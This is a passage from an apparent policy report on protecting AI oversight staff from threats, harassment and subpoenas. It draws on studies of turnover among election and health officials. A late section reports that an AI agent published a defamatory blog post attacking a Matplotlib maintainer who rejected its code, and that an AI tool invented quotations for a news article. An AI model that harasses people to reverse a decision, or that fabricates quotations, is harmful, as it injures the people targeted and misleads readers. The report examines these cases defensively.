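Pressure also came from the federal government. Huseman (2026), in *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution*, reported that the Justice Department wrote to all 50 states warning of criminal penalties for failing to preserve election records. Days earlier, a federal judge had told the administration to stop threatening election officials. Nissenbaum (2026), in *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear*, reported that court filings contained many accounts of stress and anxiety, and that federal agents had visited election offices to press officials to set ballots aside.

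Election Day seems to have been fairly calm. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) mentions one bomb threat, which briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. Nobody appears to have published a survey covering these weeks yet, so we can't say whether threats were more common than in earlier elections. Still, 45 per cent of officials had told the Brennan Center in the winter that they feared politically motivated investigations, and that fear was realistic.

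### Two decades of turnover

Joshua Ferrer and Daniel Thompson, political scientists at UCLA, built the main dataset on departures and analysed it with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024*, published in spring 2024, covers 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions. Ferrer and Thompson set out to identify who ran each even-year general election in each jurisdiction. They took most names from archived state directories and official handbooks, and filled gaps with election results, local websites, news articles and direct enquiries. They kept only jurisdictions with a complete series, which excluded Massachusetts from most of the analysis.

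Names were the main source of error. Most local election officials are women, and when a clerk marries and changes her surname, the records appear to show one person leaving and another arriving. Ferrer and Thompson therefore checked every case where two officials in the same jurisdiction shared a first or last name, and used software to find misspellings.

They then calculated four-year turnover, the share of offices whose chief official has changed since the election four years earlier. This measure includes every kind of departure, including retirement, defeat at the polls and death, but counts at most one change per office in each four-year period. Issue One found that five people held the post of elections director in Cochise County, Arizona, within about two and a half years. Those changes would count as one in this dataset, which doesn't include deputies or other staff.

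Four-year turnover among election officials rose from about 28 per cent in 2004 to 34 per cent in 2020 and 39 per cent in 2022. The 2022 figure was 4 points above the roughly 35 per cent predicted by the trend before 2020, whereas earlier figures had differed from the trend by at most 2.6 points. In its announcement, *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover*, the Bipartisan Policy Center described a steady rise with only a slight uptick after 2020, contradicting news stories about a mass exodus.

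The 2024 report's provisional figure for 2024 was lower than the one for 2022, but Ferrer and Thompson warned that it was probably an underestimate. They had collected the names in January, with almost a quarter of the four-year period left, and some state lists were already out of date. South Carolina had last updated its list in November 2023, and at least seven of its 46 county directors left in the following months.

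Turnover among election officials had reached 40.9 per cent by the November 2024 election, according to the update described in States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). If the trend from before 2020 had continued, it would have been about 36 per cent. With the update, departures no longer appear to have fallen back after 2022, and the rise after 2020 is harder to call slight. But turnover was already rising before 2020, and that long rise accounts for about 6 of the 13 points by which turnover grew between 2004 and 2024. The 2022 and 2024 figures are also partly the same evidence, because an official who left in 2021 counts in both.

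A four-year departure rate is hard to compare with an organisation's yearly resignation counts. If every official had the same chance of leaving each year, 28 per cent over four years would be about 8 per cent a year, and 41 per cent would be about 12 per cent.

The national average combines small and large places, where turnover has followed different patterns. In jurisdictions with fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover rose gradually from 27 per cent in 2004 to 40 per cent in 2024. In larger ones, it averaged around 35 per cent between 2004 and 2020, with a low of 31 per cent in 2018, then jumped to about 46 per cent in both 2022 and 2024. Only 7 per cent of jurisdictions are this large, but most Americans live in them. Since the national figure counts a small township the same as a county of a million people, it understates how many voters have a new official.

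As turnover rose, the share of chief election officials with at least six years in the role fell from 60 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2024. But many new chiefs had worked in elections before, and those who took over in large jurisdictions after 2022 had done so for 11 years on average. An oversight body that tracks only time in the current post would overestimate how much experience it is losing, and one that hires from outside the field would lose more than these figures suggest.

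### Whether threats cause departures

Departures have risen most where harassment is most common, which is the main reason to suspect a link. In EVIC's 2022 survey, 67 per cent of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 20 per cent in those with fewer than 25,000. The sudden jump in turnover also occurred in large jurisdictions.

Issue One found a similar pattern when it traced departures in 414 counties in 11 Western states from November 2020 to November 2025. Half the counties changed their chief election official at least once. The share was 80 per cent in counties where the 2020 presidential margin was 5 points or less, and 40 per cent where it exceeded 50 points. NOTUS's *Harassment Is Driving Local Election Officials in Swing States Out* reported that turnover in Michigan, Arizona and Nevada was twice as high between 2020 and 2024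 as in the previous four years.

Some officials said they left because of threats or intimidation. Lisa Marra, who ran elections in Cochise County, resigned after the county's board illegally asked her to hand over ballots for a hand count, and called her working environment "physically and emotionally threatening". Other departures are harder to classify. Cathy Darling Allen of Shasta County, California, retired with heart failure after nearly 20 years in the job, and wrote that recovery required less stress than election work allowed. A form that allows only one reason would record her departure as illness and leave out the stress of the job.

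Issue One classed about 76 per cent of the departures as voluntary, 13 per cent as due to term limits and 5 per cent as due to lost elections. Removing the last two groups from the count is useful, but the voluntary group still combines people who left because of threats with people who retired happily or found better pay.

*Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* draws on newspaper articles and counts 28 officials who resigned rather than face further harassment during the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases show that harassment can push officials out, but they can't show how often it does, because a newspaper is more likely to write about a harassed official who resigns than about one who stays.

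Nationally, turnover rose slightly more in battleground states than elsewhere. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that it rose from 33 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2022 in battleground states, and from 32 to 37 per cent elsewhere. The extra 2-point increase could be due to chance or to the larger populations of battleground jurisdictions.

The Center also linked its turnover records to the 2023 EVIC survey and found that turnover was similar in places with more and less reported harassment. This is the most direct test so far of whether harassment is the main cause of turnover, and it counts against that idea, but only weakly. An official who resigned in 2021 after months of threats wasn't there to answer in 2023, and the successor may have been harassed less. The Center noted that the survey was not designed for this purpose.

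Age probably explains part of the rise. Of the officials aged 65 or older in the 2020 EVIC survey, 62 per cent had left by early 2024, compared with 36 per cent of those between 50 and 65. The workforce had also grown older since the 2000s.

Threats almost certainly cause some departures, but we can't tell how many from the existing data. Turnover in 2024 was 41 percent, about 5 points above the old trend, and in large jurisdictions it is about 11 points above its earlier average. Threats are one possible explanation for that increase, along with exhaustion after the pandemic and a wave of retirements. In OPB's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025), Orey called the updated figures consistent with burnout, threats and harassment. That is a fair reading, but the figures are also consistent with other mixtures of causes.

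### A study of workload

Researchers have studied workload, another suspected cause, with a stronger method. In *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, Ferrer asked whether officials who have to run more elections are more likely to leave. He used voter records from 2014 to 2020 to count each jurisdiction's election days, which averaged 2.2 to 2.5 a year, and compared these counts with the turnover data.

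Busy offices differ from quiet ones in many ways besides the number of elections they run, so Ferrer used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time. Suppose that 100 counties go from four elections in two years to six, and their turnover rises from 15 to 20 per cent. In 100 other counties in the same state, the number of elections stays at four and turnover rises from 16 to 19 per cent. Turnover rose by 5 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect of the two extra elections is 2 points. Comparing each county with its own past removes the effect of lasting features such as size, and comparing counties within a state in the same year removes the effect of statewide events such as a new election law. The method assumes that turnover would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the number of elections had stayed the same.

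In Ferrer's main estimates, each additional election is associated with two-year turnover 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. He reports none of these estimates as statistically significant, but two are about twice their standard error, which is the usual threshold, so the data weakly suggest that busier officials are more likely to stay. He got similar results when he measured workload by votes cast or turnover over four years.

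The estimates are precise enough to make this null result informative. Judging by the published standard errors, they are consistent with an increase in turnover of at most about 0.8 points per additional election. Extra election days are therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise in turnover during those years.

The study doesn't rule out other effects of overwork. It counts election days but doesn't measure how many hours each election takes or how many people share the work, and a chief official may stay while exhausted deputies leave. In the Election Resilience Lab's *The HR of Democracy*, officials described frequent policy changes and several complex processes running at once, which can happen without extra elections. The data in Ferrer's study also end in 2020, just before turnover jumped, and he did not test the effect of threats. He suggests, as a topic for further research,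 that pay, the political environment and partisan pressure may matter more than workload.

A similar study of threats would need counts for each office before and after threats increased, along with counts for comparable offices where they didn't. Nobody appears to have published one for election officials. The events of 2026 may make such a study harder, because the Justice Department sent its letters to every state. NPR's *When it comes to election pressure, this year's Georgia or Michigan* (2026) also noted that the districts deciding control of Congress were spread across the country, so offices that used to be quiet could face scrutiny too, and would then no longer serve as a comparison group.

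### Intending to leave and leaving

Yuguo Liao and David Kimball of the University of Missouri-St. Louis studied what officials intend to do, in a project announced by UMSL (2024). They added questions to the 2024 EVIC survey and described the results in electionlineWeekly's *From Scarcity to Safety*. Officials with more safety concerns were more likely to want to leave. More than half of the estimated effect of working conditions (safety and resources) came through job satisfaction.

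In the Missouri-St. Louis results, safety concerns had a stronger effect on officials who felt most capable and independent in their work, and on those most committed to public service. Even small concerns could sharply reduce their job satisfaction. Feeling capable and independent made officials less sensitive to a shortage of resources, but not to safety concerns. Many AI evaluators presumably took the job out of conviction and could earn more at an AI company. The results suggest that these people would tolerate threats least well, although a manager might expect the opposite.

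But the study measured everything in one survey. An official who is fed up after an argument with a county commissioner may describe the office as less safe, rate the job lower and express a stronger wish to leave. It is plausible that threats lead to dissatisfaction and then to resignation, but a single survey can't establish that order.

People also don't always leave or stay as they intend. In a 2023 Brennan Center survey, 11 per cent of current officials said they were likely to leave before November 2024. At the average pace of departures between 2020 and 2024, about 18 per cent would have left in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that more officials left than expected to, perhaps because illness, an election defeat or a job offer is hard to foresee. Others say they want to leave but stay for years because they need the pension.

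The alternative is to ask people who have left. In *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Cain, Hunt and colleagues (2022) interviewed former local health officers and heads of local health departments in Kansas, where 51 had left because of the pandemic between March 2020 and August 2021. Interviewing leavers gives a much better account of their reasons, but a study that includes only leavers can't show whether those who stayed faced the same pressure.

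### A measurement protocol for an AI oversight body

An AI oversight body can avoid some of these gaps because it knows who all its staff are. It can record threats before anyone resigns, follow the same people over time, and compare those who leave with those who stay. The table sets out a protocol that a body with a few dozen staff could run. The thresholds are judgements based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them in an AI setting.

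| Record | How often | What to ask or note | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | As incidents occur | Date, channel, target, the decision under way at the time, whether anyone told the police | Any threat that mentions a home or relative; several incidents around one decision |
| Staff survey | Every six months, in the same months | Threats, harassment, abuse and legal pressure in the past six months; work changed or dropped; plans to leave | Anyone reports changing a finding out of fear; the survey reveals more threats than the log |
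| Staff list | Monthly | Who joined, left or moved, and who holds knowledge that no colleague has | Two departures from a team of six within a year; one planned departure with no substitute |
| Leaver interviews | At departure and a year later | All the reasons, the decisive one, the next employer | Two leavers name the same pressure |

The survey should define threat, harassment and abuse separately, preferably in the Brennan Center's words so that the results are comparable. It should also include a question that the election surveys mostly leave out: "In the past six months, did you change, delay or drop any work partly because of how someone might react?" To measure intent to leave, "Have you applied for another job in the past three months?" is probably a better question than "Are you thinking of leaving?" because it is about something the person has done.

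Comparing the survey with the log reveals threats that staff did not report. In the Brennan Center's 2025 survey, election officials never told the police about nearly two in five threats, and AI evaluators may be just as reluctant to tell their own managers. A low count in the log is also ambiguous because, as noted earlier, a successful threat may leave no trace.

Results should always include the number of people who didn't answer, so that managers can see how far the true share might differ from the reported one. If 30 of 40 staff respond and six report a threat, the share among respondents is 20 per cent. The share among all staff could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the other ten received a threat, to 40 per cent, if all of them did.

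A survey of a very small team can't be anonymous, because everyone in a group of six can guess who reported receiving threats at home. Outside researchers, such as a university team, could interview staff at several oversight bodies and publish only the combined results. This would also provide enough cases to detect patterns that no single body could see.

Departures from small teams should also be interpreted with caution. If each member of a team of six has a 12 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the team will lose at least one person in more than half of all years, and two or more in about one year in six. So two departures in a year are a reason to talk to the people who left and those who remain, but they don't prove that anything is wrong. Losing the only person who understands a particular system is urgent even if that person left for personal reasons.

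Departing staff should speak to somebody outside their line of management. They should be interviewed again a year later, because people are often careful about what they say while they still need a reference. The interviewer should let them name several reasons and then ask, "Would you have stayed if this had not happened?" Embedded evaluators may need written permission to answer, since their contracts with AI companies restrict what they can disclose. The body should agree on that permission before they start work.

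Together, the log, the survey and the staff list allow the comparison that election researchers have lacked. The body or the outside researcher can record whether each person was threatened and whether they were still in the job twelve months later. If several bodies pooled their records, they might find that 25 per cent of people who received threats left within a year (10 of 40), compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't (12 of 120). The two groups might still differ in other ways, for example if the people who received threats worked on more controversial systems, so the comparison should be between people in similar roles.

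## Protecting staff from threats and harassment

An oversight body can do a lot to protect its staff before anyone threatens them, and most of these measures are cheap. The evidence that they work is poor, because researchers have counted threats against officials far more carefully than they have tested ways of reducing them. The table therefore lists the measures mostly by cost and lead time. The costs are rough planning figures at US prices.

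| Measure | Cost | Who pays | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing home addresses and family details | About $20 to $250 per person a year, or several hours' work | Employer | It removes listings; nobody has shown that it reduces threats |
| One channel for reporting threats | Part of one person's time | Employer | None |
| Triage by someone other than the target | The same person, a deputy, and an outside specialist for serious cases | Employer | None |
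| Office security | Little for procedures, thousands of dollars for doors and cameras | Employer or landlord | None |
| Home security | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars per household | Often the employee, unless the employer agrees beforehand | None |
| Liaison with police | A few meetings and a yearly exercise | Employer and police | Officials' own accounts |
| Support after an incident | From a few days' leave to months of rent | Employer or its insurer | Indirect |

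### Home addresses and family details

In the United States, people-search sites gather addresses and relatives' names from public records and marketing lists, and sell them to anyone. An oversight body should search for each employee's name, ask the sites to delete any listings, and repeat the search every few months because listings come back. It should do the same for employees' partners and parents, whose listings often reveal the employee's address. It should also check its own website, conference biographies and company filings. A paid removal service covering 40 staff and one other adult in each household would cost between $1,600 and $20,000 a year.

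In a 2024 Consumer Reports test, requests made by hand removed about 70 per cent of listings from people-search sites within four months. The best paid services did nearly as well, and the worst removed very little. Removing staff listings should come before other protections because four months is too long to wait once a threat has arrived.

Federal judges have stronger protection. In 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband at her home in New Jersey. In 2022 Congress passed a law in Daniel's name that bars data brokers from knowingly selling the personal details of federal judges and their families. Others who post such details must take them down within 72 hours of a written request. The law makes exceptions for news reporting and matters of public concern.

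The law doesn't cover AI overseers. Some states have extended similar help to election workers. California lets them join a programme that provides a substitute postal address, and Colorado lets them ask for their personal details to be removed from public websites. A private evaluator in California has to rely on the state's general privacy law, which lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers. That law largely exempts information taken from public records, so a house bought in the evaluator's own name may still be easy to find.

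### Reporting and sorting threats

Staff should send every hostile message to one address or phone number, without first deciding whether it is serious. The person who receives the messages keeps the originals, enters them in the incident log and decides the same day what to do. Anything that mentions a weapon, a time, a home or a child goes to the police at once. Repeated messages from one sender should have their own file, even if each is mild.

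Someone other than the target should do this sorting, because some people play down threats to avoid making a fuss, while others can't stop rereading them. The target may also be about to decide something the sender cares about.

Figures from the US Justice Department's Election Threats Task Force, set up in 2021 to prosecute threats against election workers, support keeping a file on each sender. The department's *Readout of Election Threats Task Force Briefing with Election Officials and Workers* reports that in half of the investigations where the source had been identified, that person had contacted the victim more than once. Without such a file, five employees who each delete one odd email would never discover that the same person sent them all.

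A team of six evaluators inside an AI company is too small to have its own threat officer. The team's parent organisation can provide one, but the contract should allow that officer to read the messages evaluators receive, since some will refer to confidential work. The company's security staff will probably have to know about a threat to its building, but they shouldn't be the only people an evaluator can tell, because the threat might come from a company employee.

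### Security at the office and at home

Most threats made to election officials in person happen at work. *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), from the Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, a group of election and police leaders, cites the Brennan Center's 2026 survey and puts the share of in-person threats at 74 per cent for election offices, 35 per cent for polling sites and 6 per cent for homes. The base of these percentages is unclear, but it is presumably the officials who had received threats in person. An oversight body with a limited budget should therefore begin with its entrance, its visitor rules and the room where staff open the post.

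Protecting staff at home comes second because incidents there are rarer, though they can be much worse. Solomon Peña, a failed candidate for the New Mexico legislature, organised shootings at the homes of elected officials. The usual measures are locks, lighting, a camera and an alarm. The employer should decide in advance who qualifies for them and who pays, because it is hard for a frightened employee to negotiate over the bill.

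The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to assess the physical security of election offices on request. It carried out more than 1,300 of these assessments in 2023 and 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026). Nobody appears to have compared incidents at the assessed offices with incidents elsewhere, so employers can't tell from even this large programme how much an assessment helps.

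### Liaison with police

CSSE recommends that officials and police meet, share information, agree on who does what, write a plan and practise it. An AI oversight body can do this in a few afternoons. Its plan should cover swatting, in which someone makes a hoax emergency call to send armed police to a victim's address. With an employee's consent, the police can keep a note with the employee's address that warns of a possible hoax and includes a number to call.

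One in five election officials told the Brennan Center they were not at all prepared for swatting, and one in seven said the same about bomb threats. CSSE calls its five steps proven, and points out that the 2024 elections ran smoothly despite hundreds of bomb threats. But it doesn't compare places that followed the steps with places that didn't, and most bomb threats are hoaxes anyway.

Police support has helped, according to individual accounts. In CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, Jeffrey Duchin, a former health officer for Seattle and King County, described good support from the county sheriff and said the threats had since fallen markedly, although public anger about the pandemic faded over the same period.

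### Support after an incident

Health officials are a useful comparison for AI overseers because both make technical judgements that disrupt other people's plans. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, 2022) surveyed all 2,430 local health departments in the United States. Of the 583 that replied, 57 per cent reported harassment between March 2020 and January 2021, and 15 per cent reported direct threats to the safety of an individual or family.

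Ward and colleagues also used news reports and public records to list state and local health officials who had left their posts or come close to leaving. The list included 222 departures, 80 of them (36 per cent) alongside reports of harassment. Harassment did not necessarily cause those 80 departures, since 20 of the 30 people on the list who had received direct threats kept their jobs.

The list can't show how much harassment raises the risk of leaving. Of the 34 officials on it who stayed, 32 had experienced harassment, a far higher share than among those who left. This is probably because journalists rarely write about an official who stays unless there has been a conflict. The survey has the same weakness as the election surveys, because only 24 per cent of departments replied.

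Still, the study shows that many people stay at work after a threat, so an employer that waits for resignations will overlook them. Ward and colleagues found that officials were also worn down by ignored advice, small budgets and blame for policies they had not chosen. They cite research by Caillier, in which federal employees who faced intimidation on top of such treatment had a 1.8 times higher likelihood of intending to resign. One official in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* had coped with working 10 to 12 hours a day for 90 straight days, but resigned when harassment was added.

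Support should therefore include more than a counsellor's phone number. Within the first day, the employer can offer a lawyer, somewhere else to sleep and paid leave separate from the holiday allowance. A senior person should also defend the overseer's decision in public, if the overseer agrees. A manager should check on the overseer again after a week, a month and three months, because colleagues tend to stop thinking about the threats sooner than the target does. Ward and colleagues recommend peer networks and support from people who understand trauma, but they didn't test either.

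### Why most abuse is lawful

American criminal law covers only a small part of what frightens officials. The First Amendment protects insults, and even wishes that an official would die, unless they amount to a "true threat". John Keller, a senior official on the task force, defined this as "a serious expression of an intent to commit an act of unlawful violence", as quoted in Cardinal & Pine's *Election workers worry that federal threats task force isn’t enough* (2024). It is usually lawful to tell officials "You people should hang for this", but not "I know you get home at six, and I'll be waiting with a gun".

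In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court added a requirement about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. Some suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. She was so frightened that she cancelled performances. Colorado's courts convicted him of stalking after asking only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

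The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Prosecutors now have to prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. They don't have to prove that he meant to frighten anyone or planned to act. The Court reasoned that people who fear prosecution for a misunderstanding may stop saying things they have every right to say, a chilling effect on speakers.

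The test is hardest to meet when the sender is deluded and thinks the messages are welcome. If the police clearly warn him that his messages are frightening and he carries on, a prosecutor can more easily show that he knew they were frightening. The warning should come from the police or a lawyer, since a reply from the target may encourage him.

Several states have passed laws on threats to election workers since 2020. Colorado's 2022 law also covers posting an election official's personal details online when the person posting them should know that this creates an imminent and serious danger. Such laws can raise penalties and make local prosecutors more interested in these cases, but they can't make protected speech a crime. They generally don't cover AI evaluators, who depend on the ordinary laws against threats and stalking.

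### What the Election Threats Task Force achieved

After its first year, the task force had reviewed more than 1,000 hostile contacts reported by election workers. About 11 per cent met the threshold for a federal criminal investigation. Many of the rest were abusive but contained no threat of unlawful violence. These figures predate *Counterman*, so that decision can't be the reason so few qualified.

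By the end of 2024, the task force had received more than 2,000 reports, opened more than 100 investigations and prosecuted 21 cases, according to Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. That is about one prosecution for every hundred reports. The share of senders charged was probably somewhat higher, because one person often sent several messages.

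The Justice Department's *Election Threats* page lists 20 of the 21 prosecutions as of October 2024, omitting one defendant whom a jury acquitted. Twelve of the 20 defendants had been sentenced, ten of them to prison terms of between 30 days and three and a half years. At least five of the cases concerned threats or attacks against candidates or political parties, so fewer than 21 prosecutions protected election staff. Katelyn Jones threatened a Michigan official after the 2020 election and was not sentenced until January 2024. A prison sentence may deter other people, but an official under threat needs protection sooner than that.

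The task force then seems to have stopped working. In March 2025, senators wrote to the attorney general to ask about its status (Senator Hirono's office, 2025). Nikki Fisher, a former chief election security officer for Oregon's secretary of state, told The Guardian in October 2026 that it appeared "defunct in practice" and had brought no new cases. When asked about its status, the Justice Department instead pointed to indictments of foreign nationals for election fraud and identity theft. We can't tell whether the task force's prosecutions had deterred anyone.

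### What a civil judgment repaired for Freeman and Moss

Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counted ballots in Fulton County, Georgia, in November 2020. Rudy Giuliani, then a lawyer for Donald Trump, falsely accused them of fraud, and strangers sent them violent and racist messages. Freeman left her home for about two months on the FBI's advice, and Moss later left her job.

They sued Giuliani for defamation. He failed to hand over evidence, so the judge found him liable without a trial on that question, and in December 2023 a jury awarded them about $148 million. Roughly half was compensation and the rest was punishment. Giuliani filed for bankruptcy within days. In January 2025 the parties reached a settlement that let him keep his homes and belongings in exchange for an undisclosed payment and a promise not to repeat the accusations.

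The case gave Freeman and Moss money, a public finding in their favour and an end to one man's lies. But the verdict came two years after they sued, and the settlement about a year after that. The case couldn't restore Freeman's old life at home or Moss's job, and it had no effect on the strangers who had sent the threats, many of whom were never identified.

An AI overseer might find it harder to win than Freeman and Moss did. They were private individuals, but a senior regulator would normally have to prove that the speaker knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Few defendants are as well known or as rich as Giuliani was. A lawsuit makes most sense against a prominent person who keeps repeating a false claim. An employer that wants its staff to have this option should say in advance whether it will pay their lawyers.

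### When outside protection disappears

From early 2025 the federal government withdrew much of the help that election offices had relied on. The Brennan Center reported that in February the government cut about 130 CISA workers, including the agency's election security advisers. The government also stopped funding the network that election offices used to warn one another of danger. Route Fifty's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) describes how, a few days after the 2024 election, that network alerted offices in several states to a new round of emailed bomb threats and named the source.

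More services ended as the midterms approached. CISA abandoned the Election Day situation room where it had shared news of physical and cyber threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). The same outlet's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had closed its central command post and restricted threat briefings for state officials. A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson told ProPublica that CISA had strayed from its legal mission into "electioneering". CISA still held a security call with state officials 85 days before the election, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*.

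State and local governments replaced little of what was cut. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 per cent of officials said they had received no extra state or local resources to address the cuts. Norden reports that only 6 per cent thought the state and local response had fully made up for the cuts. At least 13 states had bought access to a similar information network by April 2026, so a service that had been free now depended on each state's budget.

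The clearest damage so far is to trust, and nobody appears to have shown that the cuts caused more attacks. When hackers broke into an Arizona election website in June 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office had lost confidence in the agency. The Justice Department was likewise where election officials reported threats before it began warning them about prosecution.

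A government AI institute could face the same problem if a new administration controls both its budget and its protection. It should know which services it gets free, who provides them, and what it would cost to replace each one within a month. Private evaluators who work in an AI company's building depend on the company similarly, and would lose its guards and cameras the day they lost access.

### Whether AI makes harassment cheaper

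In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and it had reserved this coding task for beginners. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets AI models act online with little supervision. It responded to the rejection with a link to the post, which was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

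The main events are well documented. At the time, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the rejected code and the agent's reply in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and confirmed running it.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but an anonymous person has good reason to deny this. The denial is plausible, since the agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and to call things out. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking, according to the statement copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh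 believes the denial. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and hasn't explained why.

The attack persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. This estimate is one person's impression of his own case. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It later withdrew the article.

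Like an AI overseer, Shambaugh could refuse approval, and the attack was meant to make him reverse a refusal. He didn't give in. The attack contained no threat of violence, so the laws on threats wouldn't have helped him, and he couldn't have sued an operator whose name he didn't know.

One case can't show how common this is, but AI clearly reduces the work needed for a personal attack. If a person needs three hours to research someone and write a convincing smear, attacking every member of a 40-person body would take three working weeks. A set of agents could do it in an afternoon. Shambaugh's warning that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people is a forecast, but a plausible one.

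AI makes hostile messages easy to produce, which also changes how an employer should read its incident log. Five hundred hostile emails used to mean that many people were angry, but now they may all come from one person. Whoever sorts them should group them by wording and timing before deciding how large a campaign is. Ignoring a real threat is more dangerous than overestimating a campaign, and staff who get used to machine-written threats may ignore the one from a man who has bought a gun. AI is much less help in carrying out an attack in person, so secure doors and police contacts matter as much as before.

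### Threats against AI evaluators

Few threats against AI evaluators and AI policy staff are publicly documented. No organisation appears to publish a count, and the closest well-documented case is that of Shambaugh, who reviews code in his spare time. Evaluators may have received few threats because hardly anyone knows their names. They may also have kept quiet about threats they received, as many election officials do.

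Threats against AI companies can also affect assessors embedded there. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an apparent threat from someone formerly linked to a protest group. The company had no embedded assessors then, but it does now, and a person waiting outside the building wouldn't know which of the people leaving were assessors.

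## Preparing for lawsuits, subpoenas and sanctions

An overseer cannot ignore a subpoena the way they might ignore an insult. Legal pressure is usually lawful, so locks and police contacts are of little use against it. An oversight body needs a lawyer who has agreed in advance to help, and a written commitment about who will pay the legal costs.

### How legal process wears people down

In the United States, a subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. In a civil lawsuit, lawyers for either side can usually issue one without asking a judge, and can send it to people who aren't part of the case. Even recipients who have done nothing wrong and successfully challenge the demand may still have to pay a lawyer and search years of messages.

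Subpoenas and lawsuits can close a research group without a court finding that its researchers broke the law. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was itself censorship. Private litigants also sued. The Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down in 2024, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026).

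Legal demands can also expose people outside the dispute. In 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed records of three New York Times reporters in a leak investigation. According to PBS's *Trump administration admits legal errors and withdraws subpoenas of 3 NYT reporters*, the government mistakenly sought the phone records of a reporter's mother, a mental health professional with confidential clients. It dropped the subpoenas in July after the judge threatened its lawyers with sanctions. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that the department complained the judge had kept core evidence from a grand jury.

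An organisation can't fully protect its correspondence, because the people it writes to keep copies. For example, Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse, told the European Parliament that a US House committee had published emails it subpoenaed from online platforms. She said the names of the platforms' employees had been removed, but those of nonprofit and European Commission staff had been left in (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action*).

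### A budget for a three-person organisation

Suppose an AI company subpoenas a three-person nonprofit that has criticised it. The company demands every message about its corporate structure or a state bill, and a list of all the nonprofit's donors. One employee also receives a subpoena in their own name, and needs a separate lawyer in case their interests differ from the nonprofit's.

The figures below are invented. They assume $500 an hour for a senior lawyer and $200 for a reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour. The full demand covers 12,000 documents, and a narrower version covers 1,000.

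| Item | Object and agree a narrower search | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, objections and negotiation | 40 hours, $20,000 | 40 hours, $20,000 |
| Copying and storing data | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Reading the documents | 20 hours, $4,000 | 240 hours, $48,000 |
| Checking for legally protected or confidential material | 5 hours, $2,500 | 40 hours, $20,000 |
| Separate lawyer for the employee | 15 hours, $7,500 | 30 hours, $15,000 |
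| Total to pay | $37,000 | $115,000 |
| Staff time | 120 hours | 400 hours |

Full compliance would take one of the three employees away from other work for ten weeks. If the company asks a judge to enforce the demand, another 60 hours of a senior lawyer's time would add $30,000 to the first column, for a total of $67,000. That is still far below the cost of handing everything over, so objecting usually makes financial sense when a demand is too broad. But a group with an income of $75,000 would spend half of it before any judge looked at the matter.

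The first two weeks after a subpoena arrives matter most, because in federal civil cases the recipient has only 14 days to object in writing to a demand for documents, or less if the deadline for compliance is earlier. After an objection, the other side has to persuade a judge to order the recipient to hand over the disputed documents, and the judge must protect a recipient who isn't part of the case from significant expense. Different rules apply to subpoenas from grand juries and Congress, and to demands for testimony.

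On the day the subpoena arrives, staff should stop deleting messages and turn off automatic deletion, because destroying evidence could turn a weak demand into a serious case. Routinely deleting old messages helps only if the organisation started doing so before the dispute. The lawyer can then offer a narrow answer, such as a signed statement about one donor, and staff can warn anyone whose confidential information might be disclosed.

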